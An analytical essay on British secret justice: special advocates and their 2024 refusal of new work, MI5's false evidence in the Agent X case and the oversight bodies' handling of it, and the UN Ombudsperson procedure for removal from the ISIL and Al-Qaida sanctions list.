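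This is a good argument for cases that a court could not otherwise try, but it is weaker as a prediction that the government would stop settling. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo detainee, accused British agencies of complicity in his torture. A court allowed a closed procedure in his case in January 2021, but the claim still ended in a settlement in July 2025. A settlement may be fairer when both the government and a special advocate know what a judge could see, but the public doesn't get the findings that the Act was supposed to provide.

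Opponents reply that evidence is worth little until someone who knows the facts has challenged it. The judge in Adam's case would see a confidently worded intelligence report and hear an advocate who doesn't know about the wedding attack it. Lord Kerr warned in *Al Rawi* that evidence nobody can properly challenge may mislead a court. Special advocates also depend on the agency for the files, and in the Agent X case MI5 misled them along with the judges.

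The advocate may also make an unfair hearing look fair. Readers of an open judgment see that a senior barrister represented the excluded person, and may assume that the barrister could do what barristers normally do. In *Tariq*, the Supreme Court endorsed the view that the system was imperfect but had the confidence of the judges who used it regularly. Those judges' opinion has some weight because they see the closed half of the case, but they cannot know what the excluded person would have said about the evidence.

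Both sides could probably agree that a closed hearing is better than no trial and worse than an open one. They disagree about how often the alternative would be no trial and how often it would be an open one. Under the Act, a judge need not decide whether immunity, redactions or a hearing limited to lawyers would have been enough. The judge must only be satisfied that the minister considered immunity. A stricter test would mean fewer closed cases and make the remaining ones easier to defend.

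### The advocates refuse new work

Special advocates have long been among the system's sharpest critics. When Ouseley asked for evidence in 2021, 33 of them signed a joint submission. Angus McCullough, who had done the work for more than 20 years, later said it set out serious and often long-standing flaws. The advocates wanted a searchable database of closed judgments and rules that let them file their own closed statements of case. But they also praised the leadership of their support office and said its service had improved markedly since 2018.

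The request for a database matters because lawyers argue from earlier decisions, and in this field many of those are secret. The Royal Courts of Justice keep paper copies in a library that the government admits has not helped advocates as intended. Lawyers on both sides rely on colleagues to remember which old judgments might matter. This presumably favours the government, which takes part in nearly every case.

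Parliament had required a review of the Act as soon as practicable after June 2018. The government did not commission it until February 2021 and published it in November 2022. Ouseley's terms of reference covered how the procedure worked, not whether it should exist. He concluded that the procedure was meeting its objectives and that most of the fears expressed in Parliament had not come true. But he made 20 recommendations and called for urgent action on support for the advocates, which was especially poor in Northern Ireland.

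The government did not reply for 18 months. McCullough stopped taking new cases in October 2023. On 15 April 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 King's Counsel, told the Attorney General that they could not "in good professional conscience" accept new appointments either. *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024), in which McCullough explained their position, reports that they were most of the practising advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. He argued that secrecy made some unfairness inevitable, but that poor support added unfairness the government could have avoided. Pay rates had also stayed the same since 2001.

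The refusal gave the advocates leverage because the rules forbid a minister to rely on closed material at such a hearing until the excluded party has a special advocate. The legal journalist Rozenberg pointed to a recent order for closed proceedings involving a former civil servant suspected of leaking secrets, which might have no effect if no advocate could be found. If most of the advocates jointly refuse work, the government may be unable to use its evidence, whereas ministers can take their time replacing a reviewer who resigns.

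### The government's reply and what followed

The government replied on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. According to the Law Gazette, the Ministry of Justice said it was taking forward 16 of the 20 recommendations. That count overstates the change, because the government regarded some of the 16 as existing practice and, contrary to part of Ouseley's advice, insisted on a taint check for every appointment. It promised two databases, more training and an office for the advocates in Belfast, but gave no dates.

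In one of the four rejected proposals, Ouseley wanted advocates to be able to attend mediation and put points privately to the government's side. The government answered that mediation deals with open matters and takes place in rooms that are not secure. Those are reasons to keep advocates out of the joint meeting, but they don't explain why an advocate could not speak separately to government lawyers who already know the secrets. The government agreed to keep that possibility under review. In a case that settles, such a conversation may be the only chance for anyone to use the closed evidence on the claimant's behalf.

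McCullough called the reply "profoundly disappointing". He wrote in *Washed-up* (McCullough, 2024) that he would return only when the government had carried out Ouseley's recommendations, and that other advocates would decide for themselves. After the election, Richard Hermer, who had worked on many closed cases as a barrister, became Attorney General (UK Human Rights Blog, July 2024).

Progress since then has been slow. Minutes of the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025) record that one set of rule changes took effect on 12 September 2025. The next month the committee approved another rule, planned for April 2026, to let advocates file a statement of their position in the closed case. Almost three years after Ouseley's report, it had not decided whether to issue the fuller practice direction he wanted.

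The annual reports now list each case in roughly the form he proposed. He had thought the Act might allow a delay of at most six months, but the report for the year to June 2024 took about 20 months and the next one about 12. The ministry says the courts now have enough cleared staff, but its June 2026 report does not mention the databases or the Belfast office.

It is unclear whether the refusal continues in 2026. The 25 advocates do not seem to have announced an end to it, and they may have returned to work one at a time or not at all. The system still operates. Two special advocates accepted appointments in a major torture case in mid-2024, within weeks of the group's letter, and advocates were acting in the High Court case about the Afghanistan inquiry in 2026.

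### The raid on an advocate's safe

That torture case led to the most serious recent dispute about the advocates' independence. Abu Faraj al-Libi, who is detained at Guantánamo Bay, claims that MI5 and MI6 supplied questions for interrogators who were torturing him at secret CIA prisons. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had also acted for Abu Zubaydah and still had the closed files from that case in her safe. She had asked the support office in July 2025 and again in November to collect some of them.

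At closed hearings in November and December, Toney used what she knew from the Zubaydah case to argue that the government should search for more documents. Government lawyers also referred to the earlier case, and none objected. On 16 December the judge, Sir Martin Chamberlain, ruled in her favour on how wide the search should be.

MI6 was by now pressing for the files. Toney suggested keeping them until a hearing on 23 February 2026, and said that if the government disagreed, she might ask the judge. On 19 January an MI6 lawyer replied to government colleagues that trust in Toney had been "dented", and raised the idea of reporting her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. An MI5 lawyer added the next day that they might write to the Attorney General, who appoints special advocates.

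At 14:08 on 20 January, a government security officer emailed Toney to say that staff would collect everything that day. She replied 23 minutes later that she was out, that they would need her help to find the right papers, and that she did not agree to them removing notes she had written. The officer had already left and did not see her reply. Soon after three o'clock the group, which included someone from the team of government lawyers opposing her in court, opened her safe, took the files and deleted a folder from her secure computer. They also picked up papers she held for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, then put them back.

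Chamberlain found that MI6 had not acted for an improper purpose, because it had general security reasons for wanting the files back. He also found that the entry was lawful, because staff at the chambers had let the group in. But there had never been any basis for suggesting that Toney had behaved improperly, and the support office should have resisted the demand. He called it "glaringly inappropriate" that a member of the opposing legal team had gone through her safe. The notes went into sealed bags, no government lawyer read them, and Toney got them back after a hearing on 6 February. The head of the government's legal service apologised for "a collective failure".

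The emails show a weakness in any system of cleared outsiders. Toney needed clearance to do her job, and lawyers for the agencies she was opposing considered using the vetting system against her when she was doing that job well. She kept her clearance and won the argument, but a less experienced advocate might have given up the files without telling the judge.

The judgment also requires advocates to get permission from the government or the court before using closed documents from one case in another. Chamberlain acknowledged that advocates had sometimes used knowledge from other cases to show that the government had failed in its duty of candour, and said that they could still do so with the court's permission. A commissioner's inspectors can routinely look for patterns across many files without such permission.

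The Government Legal Department is now writing rules on how officials may collect papers from advocates. It planned to consult the advocates, the courts and the intelligence agencies on its draft. Chamberlain said that only the support office should collect the papers, and he will decide whether the court should take further action once he has seen the finished rules.

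## The Agent X case, in which MI5 misled its commissioner

In February 2022, two special advocates doubted what MI5 had told the High Court about its dealings with a BBC journalist. Six months later, IPCO's inspectors found a document in MI5's files that supported those doubts. MI5 assured the advocates and the inspectors that they were wrong, and both groups dropped the point. MI5's false account stood until the journalist produced a recording at the end of 2024.

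### The telephone calls

In 2020 Daniel De Simone of the BBC was investigating a violent neo-Nazi, now known as Agent X, who informed for MI5 on extremist networks. On 8 June MI5's head of communications, whom the courts call Officer 2, telephoned De Simone and told him that X was an informant, to persuade him to leave X out of a forthcoming story. De Simone wrote for the BBC that he had already heard this and said so to MI5. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, count nine calls between Officer 2 and De Simone, one of them 45 minutes long. Officer 2 also departed from MI5's policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND) when discussing five other people De Simone was investigating.

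By late 2021 the BBC was planning a programme about X. It would allege that he had abused two female partners and that, to terrorise and control one of them, Beth, he had told her he worked for MI5. It would also argue that MI5 should have realised he was unsuitable as an informant. In January 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court for an injunction to stop the programme.

A deputy director of MI5, known as Witness A, signed a statement in support. He wrote that in the discussions of June 2020 MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied that X was an informant. He had not taken part in the calls.

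The judge, Sir Martin Chamberlain, relied partly on this statement when he allowed a closed material procedure. If MI5 had admitted telling the BBC about X's role, it could hardly have argued that national security required the court to keep that role from the BBC. Chamberlain let the BBC broadcast the story in May 2022 without naming X. The false statement changed how much of the case he heard in secret, but it probably did not affect X's anonymity, since the BBC still does not ask to name him.

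### Eleven questions and eight days

On 13 February the special advocates representing the BBC's interests in the closed hearings asked for MI5's notes of the conversations. The government replied that there were none, but that MI5 had "evidently" kept to its policy, because officers would have recorded any departure from it and the BBC had not claimed that there was one. But De Simone had told the court two weeks earlier that Witness A's account differed from his own memory in several respects.

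The advocates sent back eleven more questions. They asked what searches MI5 had made, how sure Witness A was, and whether the officer who spoke to De Simone could make a statement. The answers arrived eight days later, after the hearing on the closed procedure and five days before the main hearing. MI5 said that nobody had made notes and that it had no policy of noting all calls with journalists. It did not consider a statement from the officer necessary or proportionate.

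Officer 2 later told investigators that he had "almost certainly" made notes, which he no longer had. MI5 also had a written policy requiring staff to record every contact with the media.

De Simone could have exposed the falsehood immediately, but the questions and answers were closed. The advocates could not discuss them with him without permission, and he did not know that anyone was asking them. He first saw part of the exchange in March 2025.

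### What the inspectors found and then removed

Before an inspection, MI5 gives IPCO a complete list of the informants it authorised in the period, and IPCO chooses which cases to examine. IPCO had never examined X's case. According to a statement from IPCO (2025), it first heard of the matter in January 2022, when MI5 wrote to say that the BBC wanted to reveal X's role. Inspectors carried out an initial review in May and a detailed inspection in August.

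The inspectors found serious faults in MI5's records and in how it had looked after the safety of X and the people around him. They also found a document authorising Officer 2 to tell the BBC about X if he thought it necessary. In a draft sent to MI5 in February 2023, they concluded that Officer 2 had told the BBC, and called the decision "extraordinary".

IPCO normally shows an agency its draft so the agency can correct factual mistakes. MI5 used that chance to deny the central finding. IPCO asked for supporting records at a meeting in April, and Leveson put the request in writing in December. He told MI5 that he was entitled to infer, on the balance of probabilities, that it had disclosed X's role, and that it had never explained how else it had persuaded De Simone to drop the story.

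MI5 could not produce any records from the time of the calls. Instead it offered firm assurances and copies of the evidence it had submitted to the High Court. In March 2024 IPCO issued a final report that no longer contained the finding. The BBC identified three false statements that had replaced it.

| Subject | IPCO's final report | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| MI5's plan for the calls | Officers agreed not to reveal X's role | They planned to stop the story by revealing it |
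| Notes of the calls | MI5 policy did not require staff to record all such exchanges | MI5 policy did require it |
| De Simone's court statement | It confirmed that MI5 had not revealed X's role | It did not say this |

### Why the Commissioner gave way

IPCO says it relied on MI5's assurances, the evidence to the High Court, and the fact that De Simone had not told the court that MI5 had disclosed X's role. It also argues that the point was not material to its inspection. MI5 should have kept a clear record of such an important decision whether or not it told the BBC, and the final report criticised the missing records more firmly than the draft had.

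The statement deserved some weight because a senior officer had signed it for a High Court judge, and lying in such a statement can be contempt of court. But it was a year old when IPCO sent out its draft, and it contained the same denial the inspectors had already rejected on the basis of the documents. De Simone's silence was also weak evidence, because nobody had asked him the question directly. IPCO accepts that its own interpretation caused the error about his statement.

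The argument about materiality explains why IPCO might have left the question open, but not why the final report gave the wrong answer. The draft had linked the decision to protecting informants' identity, one of the most fundamental requirements of the rules on informants, so the inspectors had evidently thought it important.

IPCO also had more options than it used. MI5 told the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that the inspectors had reviewed only records, had planned a further inspection but decided against it, and had said they were unlikely to change their conclusions without new evidence. MI5's barrister later conceded that the passage containing this account was not candid enough, so it deserves some caution. If the account is accurate, IPCO changed its conclusion after receiving more assurances but no new records.

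Carr and colleagues were kinder, writing that neither the special advocates nor the Commissioner could take the matter further when faced with clear denials. That is fair to the advocates, who had five days and could not speak to De Simone. But the Commissioner had more than a year and a statutory power to require MI5's staff to help him. His inspectors could have questioned Officer 2 or asked De Simone what MI5 had said to him, which would not have confirmed anything about X. At the least, IPCO could have kept its finding and printed MI5's denial beside it.

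### One officer's word

Beth had meanwhile brought a human rights claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, alleging that MI5 had failed to protect her from X. MI5 would neither confirm nor deny to her that X was its informant, and it again relied on Witness A.

In December 2023 Witness A made a closed statement for the Tribunal. He or she mentioned IPCO's draft report and said that MI5 had concerns about some of its methods and conclusions, but did not mention that MI5 had policies on when officers may depart from NCND.

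The Tribunal has its own barrister to examine closed material. According to *Beth v Security Service* (Singh 2025), the barrister saw papers showing that IPCO had first found a departure from the policy and then changed its mind. She decided that she could not question IPCO's conclusion, and did not pursue the point. In June 2024 the Tribunal ruled for MI5, which it said had gone to "extensive lengths" to uphold the policy.

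MI5 used its evidence to the High Court to persuade IPCO, and IPCO's revised report then discouraged the Tribunal's barrister from questioning MI5. All of them had relied on what Officer 2 said he remembered, although it may have looked as if several independent bodies had checked the account.

The overseers also failed to compare what they knew. From February 2023 IPCO had a draft that contradicted MI5's evidence to the High Court, but Chamberlain did not learn about it until 2025, from a closed document he had pressed MI5 to disclose. MI5 had the main duty to tell him, but a routine way for inspectors to alert a judge could have exposed the false statement almost two years before the journalist did.

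### The recording

On 18 November 2024 De Simone wrote to MI5 that the BBC planned to report the truth about the calls. The government's lawyers replied that MI5 stood by all of Witness A's account, and invited De Simone to provide evidence. On 13 December members of MI5's legal team went to the BBC's headquarters and listened to a recording of one call. Five days later the government told Chamberlain that its evidence might be wrong. Witness A apologised to the court in January 2025.

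Even then MI5 would not confirm that X was an informant. It accepted that the recording was genuine and that its officer had broken the policy, but maintained that the policy still applied. MI5 gave up this position in late May, shortly before a hearing in front of three senior judges.

MI5 also set up two inquiries, a disciplinary investigation by its own staff and an external review by the lawyer Sir Jonathan Jones. Both concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court. Jones argued that MI5 had nothing to gain from lying about calls it had authorised, and that Officer 2 would have known De Simone could contradict him. This was plausible, but neither inquiry asked De Simone for his account or records before reaching its conclusions. Jones also did not speak to Officer 2 before his first report, and MI5 had instructed him in his terms of reference not to make findings about why particular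 people had acted as they did.

Jones wrote a closed report and an open one. MI5's director general of strategy, its third most senior official, assured the court that the open version was "fair and accurate". The government resisted giving the closed version to the special advocates, but MI5 handed it over after Chamberlain indicated that he would probably order its disclosure.

The open version left out IPCO's investigation and the Commissioner's initial conclusion that MI5 had disclosed X's role. It also left out much of what officers other than Officer 2 had known. A member of the public reading it could not have noticed these omissions. If the reviewed agency can decide what goes into the open version of a report, someone independent has to read both versions and say whether they match.

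### Two judgments in July 2025

On 2 July 2025 Carr and the other judges held that MI5 had misled the High Court, the Tribunal, the special advocates and the Commissioner. They wrote that every independent check on MI5 depends on MI5's candour. They found the two inquiries so deficient that they could not rely on either, and called for a "robust and independent investigation", preferably by IPCO. They postponed the question of contempt until that investigation was finished.

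The judges also clarified that NCND is a policy the government must justify in each case, and that it does not exempt a party from its ordinary duties in court. An agency that wants to rely on NCND must tell the judge, in closed session if necessary, about any occasion when it has departed from the policy.

Their most practical guidance concerned "corporate" statements, in which one official gives evidence on behalf of a whole organisation. The official must now identify who supplied each piece of information and how confident that person is. Those people must check the relevant passage, and the official must state whether anybody has tested their account. If Witness A had done this in 2022, his statement would have shown that it rested on one colleague's memory of calls from 19 months earlier.

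The Tribunal agreed with the High Court on 30 July. Singh wrote that the questions went beyond contempt to whether MI5 had fully met its duty of candour, and that those responsible might include lawyers who had helped draft the statement. In a letter the same day, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025) formally asked Leveson to investigate. Its questions covered how MI5 had dealt with IPCO's queries as well as with Beth's claim.

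### Goldring's findings

Leveson appointed his deputy, Sir John Goldring, to lead the work. It required wider legal powers, which Starmer, then Prime Minister, provided in a formal direction on 16 September 2025. The head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, assured Leveson that the team could read confidential legal advice where necessary (IPCO). This mattered because lawyers had helped prepare the false evidence. Goldring's team could also question witnesses and start from the recording, which the 2022 inspectors had not had.

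His open report, which followed a closed one, appeared on 16 July 2026 and was much harsher than MI5's own inquiries. According to IPCO's summary, the officer who spoke to De Simone knew throughout what he had done and did not report it. Others at MI5 also knew, but allowed a false account to become established. According to the law firm Irwin Mitchell, Goldring found that one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies", which became the basis of MI5's account, and that another had helped to sustain that account by misrepresenting what he had heard.

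Goldring also found that nobody had obtained proper authorisation for the disclosure. The High Court had accepted in 2025 that Officer 2 was authorised, and IPCO's 2023 draft had also treated the disclosure as authorised. IPCO's inspectors had been right about what happened on the calls, but apparently too generous about whether MI5 had followed its own procedure.

X's file contained evidence that should have made officers look further before they denied the disclosure. Instead, MI5 twice gave IPCO a wrong assurance, relying on the answers it had given to the court and the special advocates. Goldring thought MI5 should "certainly" have made more checks the second time. He also criticised MI5's lawyers for assuming that everyone who contributed to a witness statement understood the duty of candour, and for not explaining it to them.

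McCallum has started what IPCO calls a major programme of work to correct these failings, and Leveson has promised to report again if progress is too slow. MI5 had already changed how it handles informants after the 2022 inspection, and inspectors have tested those changes. It will be harder to test whether officers now tell the truth. An inspector can check that MI5 has trained its staff and that witness statements name their sources, but would need independent evidence to catch another false assurance.

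### An investigator with a stake in the answer

IPCO had been misled, but it had also accepted and repeated the false account, and it was now investigating how this had happened. Goldring had worked there since 2017, according to IPCO's *Sir John Goldring Retires as Deputy Investigatory Powers Commissioner* (2026), so he was a colleague of Leveson and the inspectors while they were deciding whether to keep their finding. In a letter of October 2025, IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court*, Leveson described a small team that included an IPCO inspector, with help from the office's managers and lawyers when required. Leveson, who had approved the mistaken report, sent Goldring's findings to the Prime Minister.

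This probably did not make the investigation too gentle on MI5. IPCO had reason to be angry, and its own mistake was easier to excuse the more cleverly MI5 had deceived it. The danger was that nobody would properly examine IPCO's mistake. IPCO's summary of the core findings covers only MI5, not whether the Commissioner should have kept to his draft or questioned more people. Leveson correctly stated that MI5 misled IPCO, but IPCO's inspectors had already worked out the right answer.

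There were still good reasons to choose IPCO. It had security-cleared staff who knew how MI5 handles informants, and both courts had asked for IPCO after the mistake became public. The judges also received the closed report, so somebody outside IPCO could compare it with the evidence. An outsider would not necessarily have done better. Jones was one, and his review failed because its terms of reference were narrow and he did not question some witnesses. A sensible compromise would have been to let Goldring investigate MI5 and ask a cleared person with no connection to IPCO to write a separate, shorter report on why the Commissioner gave way.

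### No proceedings for contempt

On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided not to begin contempt proceedings against any officer, the director general or MI5 itself. The judges said that such proceedings "would not be in the public interest", according to Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). They left open the possibility that police would find enough evidence of an offence, such as perverting the course of justice, to pass to prosecutors. McCallum apologised again for "serious failures".

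In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator David Allen Green sets out the court's reasons and attacks several of them. The judges said that a fine would take money away from fighting terrorism. Green replies that courts fine water companies for pollution even though the companies could spend the money on preventing it. The judges doubted that MI5 is a separate legal entity that a court could hold in contempt. Green suggests that the director general could stand in for it, as chief constables do for their police forces. The judges also thought the court was poorly placed to test the evidence, which Green finds strange because testing evidence is a court's main job.

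He accepts one of their arguments, that a court cannot punish somebody just because an investigator has found that the person lied. The court has to decide the facts for itself, and some of the findings remain in dispute. The officers could have faced up to two years in prison, so they would have been entitled to challenge the evidence at a proper hearing. That hearing would have involved secret files and taken place more than four years after the false statement.

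A reviewer can therefore tell the public that officers lied without any legal penalty following. Green doubts that prosecutors will act either, because they must also consider the public interest and the High Court has already given its opinion on that. The officers may still lose their jobs. *Σκάνδαλο στην MI5* (Enikos, a Greek news site, September 2026), citing the BBC, reported resignations and disciplinary proceedings at MI5. But the threat of contempt is not much of a deterrent if an officer can expect a lie to stay secret for years and then, at worst, to end their career.

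### Should lying to an inquiry be a crime?

The government responded on the day Goldring's report appeared, with the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promising "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5 (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). More oversight would help if it gave inspectors the time and staff to question officers as well as read files, but less if it added another body that relied on the same assurances.

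A change in the criminal law might do more. Campaigners have long called for a "Hillsborough law", named after the 1989 football stadium disaster, that would place a statutory duty of candour on public bodies. People disagree about whether it should apply fully to the intelligence agencies. Press TV's *Revealed* (November 2026) reported that leaked emails showed MI5 lobbying against legislation that would criminalise lying to investigations. It said MI5 wanted either the agencies exempted or the legislation rejected by the House of Lords. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has a motive to embarrass MI5, so the claim needs confirmation from a more reliable source.

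The agencies have a respectable argument for some special treatment. An officer who answered every question from an ordinary public inquiry might expose an informant, and might not be able to explain a refusal without revealing the secret. But this is a reason to let officers answer a cleared person in secret, not to let them give false answers. In the Agent X case, Witness A could have told Chamberlain the truth in closed session without any risk to X.

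Lying to a court can already be contempt or a more serious crime, so a new offence would add little in court cases. It could help inspectors more. The contempt case was about false evidence to the courts, but MI5 also gave its false account to IPCO in letters and meetings during an inspection. An officer who knew that a false answer to an inspector was a crime might check the file before answering. Parliament would have to make clear that the offence covered routine inspections as well as formal inquiries, and prosecutors would still need to prove that the officer had lied deliberately.

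### Did oversight fail or recover?

Oversight arguably failed here because it depended on the BBC twice. IPCO looked at X's file only after MI5 told it about the BBC's planned programme, and MI5 admitted the truth only after its lawyers heard the recording. Without De Simone's notes and recordings, the false finding would probably still stand in IPCO's report and in the Tribunal's judgment.

IPCO's public reports would not have corrected the error either. The reports for 2022 and 2023 referred to a historical MI5 informant case without naming X. IPCO left the case out of its report for 2024 because it had done no inspection work on the case that year. Yet IPCO had issued the final inspection report, with the false finding, in March 2024.

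The more favourable view is that cleared people noticed the problem early and eventually established the facts. The special advocates asked the right questions within weeks, and the inspectors found the crucial document within months. In 2025 Carr and colleagues commended the advocates for their "central role" in bringing the matter to light, alongside De Simone and the BBC. A journalist with a recording could prove that MI5's evidence was false, but not who inside MI5 had known. Goldring could find out who had known because he had access to the files and the staff. The public could read his main conclusions 19 months after MI5's lawyers heard the recording.

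Both accounts are accurate, but they describe different abilities. Britain's cleared reviewers could investigate a lie thoroughly and publish their findings once good evidence had arrived from outside. Earlier, when the only evidence against MI5 was in its own files, they had failed to hold to the correct account. The second ability matters more in most secret work, because an outsider rarely takes part in the crucial conversation and keeps a recording of it.

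MI5 apologised to Beth and paid her compensation earlier in 2026, so the Tribunal will presumably never rule on her claim that MI5 failed to protect her. The Centre for Women's Justice says in *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings' by MI5* that she has always worried that MI5 may be using other informants who are dangerous to women. The public learned about X only because he boasted of his role to Beth and MI5 later had to confirm it. IPCO could look for similar cases by randomly sampling informant files in which MI5 answered an inspector's doubts without producing a record, then questioning the officers involved separately.

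## The United Nations Ombudsperson for the terrorist sanctions list

In the Agent X case, the British government could authorise an investigator to read MI5's files. A reviewer who serves many states has no single government that can authorise this kind of access. The nearest existing example is the Ombudsperson who considers requests for removal from the United Nations (UN) Security Council's ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions list. Much of the evidence belongs to individual states, and the Ombudsperson cannot make them hand it over. However, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless states act to stop it, so it has more force than the advice of Britain's terrorism reviewer.

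### How a name gets onto the list

The list grew out of sanctions that the Security Council imposed on the Taliban in 1999 and soon extended to Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaida. In 2015 the Council added ISIL, also known as Islamic State, to the list's title. A committee of all 15 Council members runs the list. Any UN member can propose a name, which goes on the list if no committee member objects.

The proposing state (the "designating state") explains its case to the committee but may keep parts of the explanation confidential. It does not have to hand over the underlying intelligence. The person does not have to have been convicted or even charged, because the committee considers only whether he is associated with ISIL or Al-Qaida, for example by raising money or recruiting for them.

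Once a person is on the list, every state must freeze his assets, refuse him entry and keep weapons from him, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024). UN officials publish a "narrative summary" of the reasons for the listing. They have three working days to notify the countries where he lives and holds nationality, according to the Charity & Security Network. He therefore has no chance to answer the allegations before the sanctions begin.

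### The Kadi cases

Before 2009 a listed person could not take his case to anyone independent. He could ask a government to argue for him, and from 2006 he could write to a UN office called the Focal Point, which passed requests on to states. Any one committee member could still block his removal.

The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets to comply with the listing, and he challenged the freeze in the EU courts. In 2005 a lower EU court largely declined to review it because the freeze carried out a Security Council decision. The European Court of Justice reversed that ruling in *Kadi and Al Barakaat v Council* (2008). It held that EU courts must test EU measures against fundamental rights even when the Security Council requires them. The EU had not told Kadi the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself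 and no court could check the case. The judges annulled the freeze as it applied to him but gave the EU three months to correct the procedure.

The UN Charter required European governments to enforce a list that their own courts might now refuse to enforce. More victories like Kadi's could have opened gaps in the sanctions across Europe. According to the United Nations, the Security Council established the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009 through Resolution 1904.

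The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, initially could not recommend a result, and removal still needed every committee member's agreement. In June 2011 the Council let her make recommendations and changed the voting rule in the applicant's favour. Kadi applied to her, and the committee removed him from the list in October 2012.

His court case continued because the EU had frozen his assets again in November 2008, based on a summary of reasons from the committee. In 2013 the European Court of Justice upheld a decision against this second freeze. Nobody had given the EU courts any evidence for the allegations in the summary. The judges accepted that a court might examine secret evidence without showing it to the person concerned, but if the authorities did not produce the evidence, the court had to decide on the material it had. They also found that the UN procedure, even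 with an Ombudsperson, did not provide effective judicial protection.

Prost's successor, Catherine Marchi-Uhel, had been a judge in France and in international courts. In a talk published by the United Nations (2016), she described the roles of judge and Ombudsperson as "surprisingly similar". An Ombudsperson weighs evidence and hears from the person concerned, but a court can usually order disclosure and publish its reasons.

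### A request from start to finish

Yassine Chekkouri's request shows how the procedure works. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, sent it to the committee on 23 June 2023, according to his *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024), one of his twice-yearly reports to the Security Council. Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia, had been appointed in January 2022 (European Sanctions, *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed*, 2022).

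The Ombudsperson then had four months to gather information, which he could extend by two. He asked committee members and other relevant states, including the designating state and the petitioner's own country, for facts and supporting documents. He also consulted the Monitoring Team, a group of experts who assist the committee. The Ombudsperson can shorten this stage if the designating state doesn't oppose removal. In Chekkouri's case it lasted the full six months.

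The dialogue comes next. It lasts two months and can run for two more. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner and usually travels to interview him. Malanjum considered meeting in person critical for judging someone's credibility and state of mind. In one case he could not reach the petitioner for security reasons, so he interviewed a relative and a lawyer instead.

On 23 April 2024 Malanjum submitted a "comprehensive report", which analyses the information and recommends whether the person should stay on the list. The test is whether there is a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today. An Ombudsperson does not decide whether the committee was right to list the person in the first place, and a national court's findings are not binding. Lang (2021), in *Non Judicial Adjudication in International Law*, treats this fresh look at the evidence as a protection for petitioners.

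Malanjum presented the report to the committee on 21 June and could answer members' questions. What happens next depends on the recommendation, under a rule that the United Nations Security Council set out in Resolution 2253 (2015) and has since kept:

- If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list. A committee member can still propose removal, but every member must then agree.
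- If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them.
- If the members do not all agree, any one of them can have the chair refer the question to the Security Council within those 60 days. The sanctions continue until the Council decides.

A state that objects to a removal must therefore persuade the other 14 members or take the dispute to the Council. The second route favours the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), any of which could presumably veto the removal there. In the office's first decade, neither the committee nor the Council is known to have overturned a recommendation.

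Chekkouri left the list on 23 August 2024. The table compares his case with four others, using dates from that report and the next one, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025).

| Case | Sent to committee | Report submitted | Report presented | Decision | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 26 May 2023 | 26 March 2024 | 5 July 2024 | Kept, 5 July 2024 | 406 |
| 107 (Chekkouri) | 23 June 2023 | 23 April 2024 | 21 June 2024 | Removed, 23 August 2024 | 427 |
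| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 20 July 2024 | 7 October 2024 | Kept, 7 October 2024 | 382 |
| 109 (Lionel Dumont) | 28 December 2023 | 28 October 2024 | 23 December 2024 | Removed, 21 February 2025 | 421 |
| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 | Kept, 7 March 2025 | 389 |

All five reports took almost exactly the maximum of ten months. The committee refused requests on the day Malanjum presented his report, but Dumont came off the list exactly 60 days after the presentation. That suggests the committee let the 60-day period run out and nobody needed to vote for Dumont's removal.

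### Seventy-two removals

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 requests. The full procedure had led to 105 decisions, 72 granting the request and 33 refusing it. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations had left the list. The committee had removed four more people before the procedure finished.

The 69% success rate shows that the office can change results, but it doesn't mean that 69% of all listings were wrong. People with stronger cases may be more likely to apply, and some may have cut their links with a terrorist group after the committee listed them. Petitioners have done less well more recently, and three of the five cases above ended in refusal.

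Few people apply. The office received no new requests between late March and late September 2024, and accepted only one in the following six months. Malanjum thought many listed people and their governments did not know about the procedure, so he made a particular effort to publicise it in South-East Asia. People on most other UN sanctions lists cannot use the procedure and must apply through the Focal Point, which received additional duties in 2024, according to a United Nations budget committee.

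The committee removed three entries from the list on 24 October 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). Removals can follow an Ombudsperson's recommendation, but governments can also propose them.

### Access one state at a time

No vetting agency can clear a reviewer to read the secrets of every UN member. The office therefore negotiates with each state over how it might share classified information. Malanjum's reports count 22 standing agreements or arrangements and one with Syria for sharing case by case. The United Nations' *Arrangements/Agreements for Access to Confidential/Classified/Sensitive Information* names 21 states besides Syria. Austria and Romania have formal agreements, and the other 19 have arrangements:

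- **Permanent members of the Council:** Britain, France and the United States
- **Other states:** Australia, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Iraq, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Portugal and Switzerland

Russia and China are missing from the list, although both always sit on the committee. Egypt, India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are also missing. Even the United States did not make an arrangement until November 2015, more than five years after Prost started work. The number of arrangements has since grown slowly, from 19 in August 2017 (United Nations, 2017) to 22 in March 2025.

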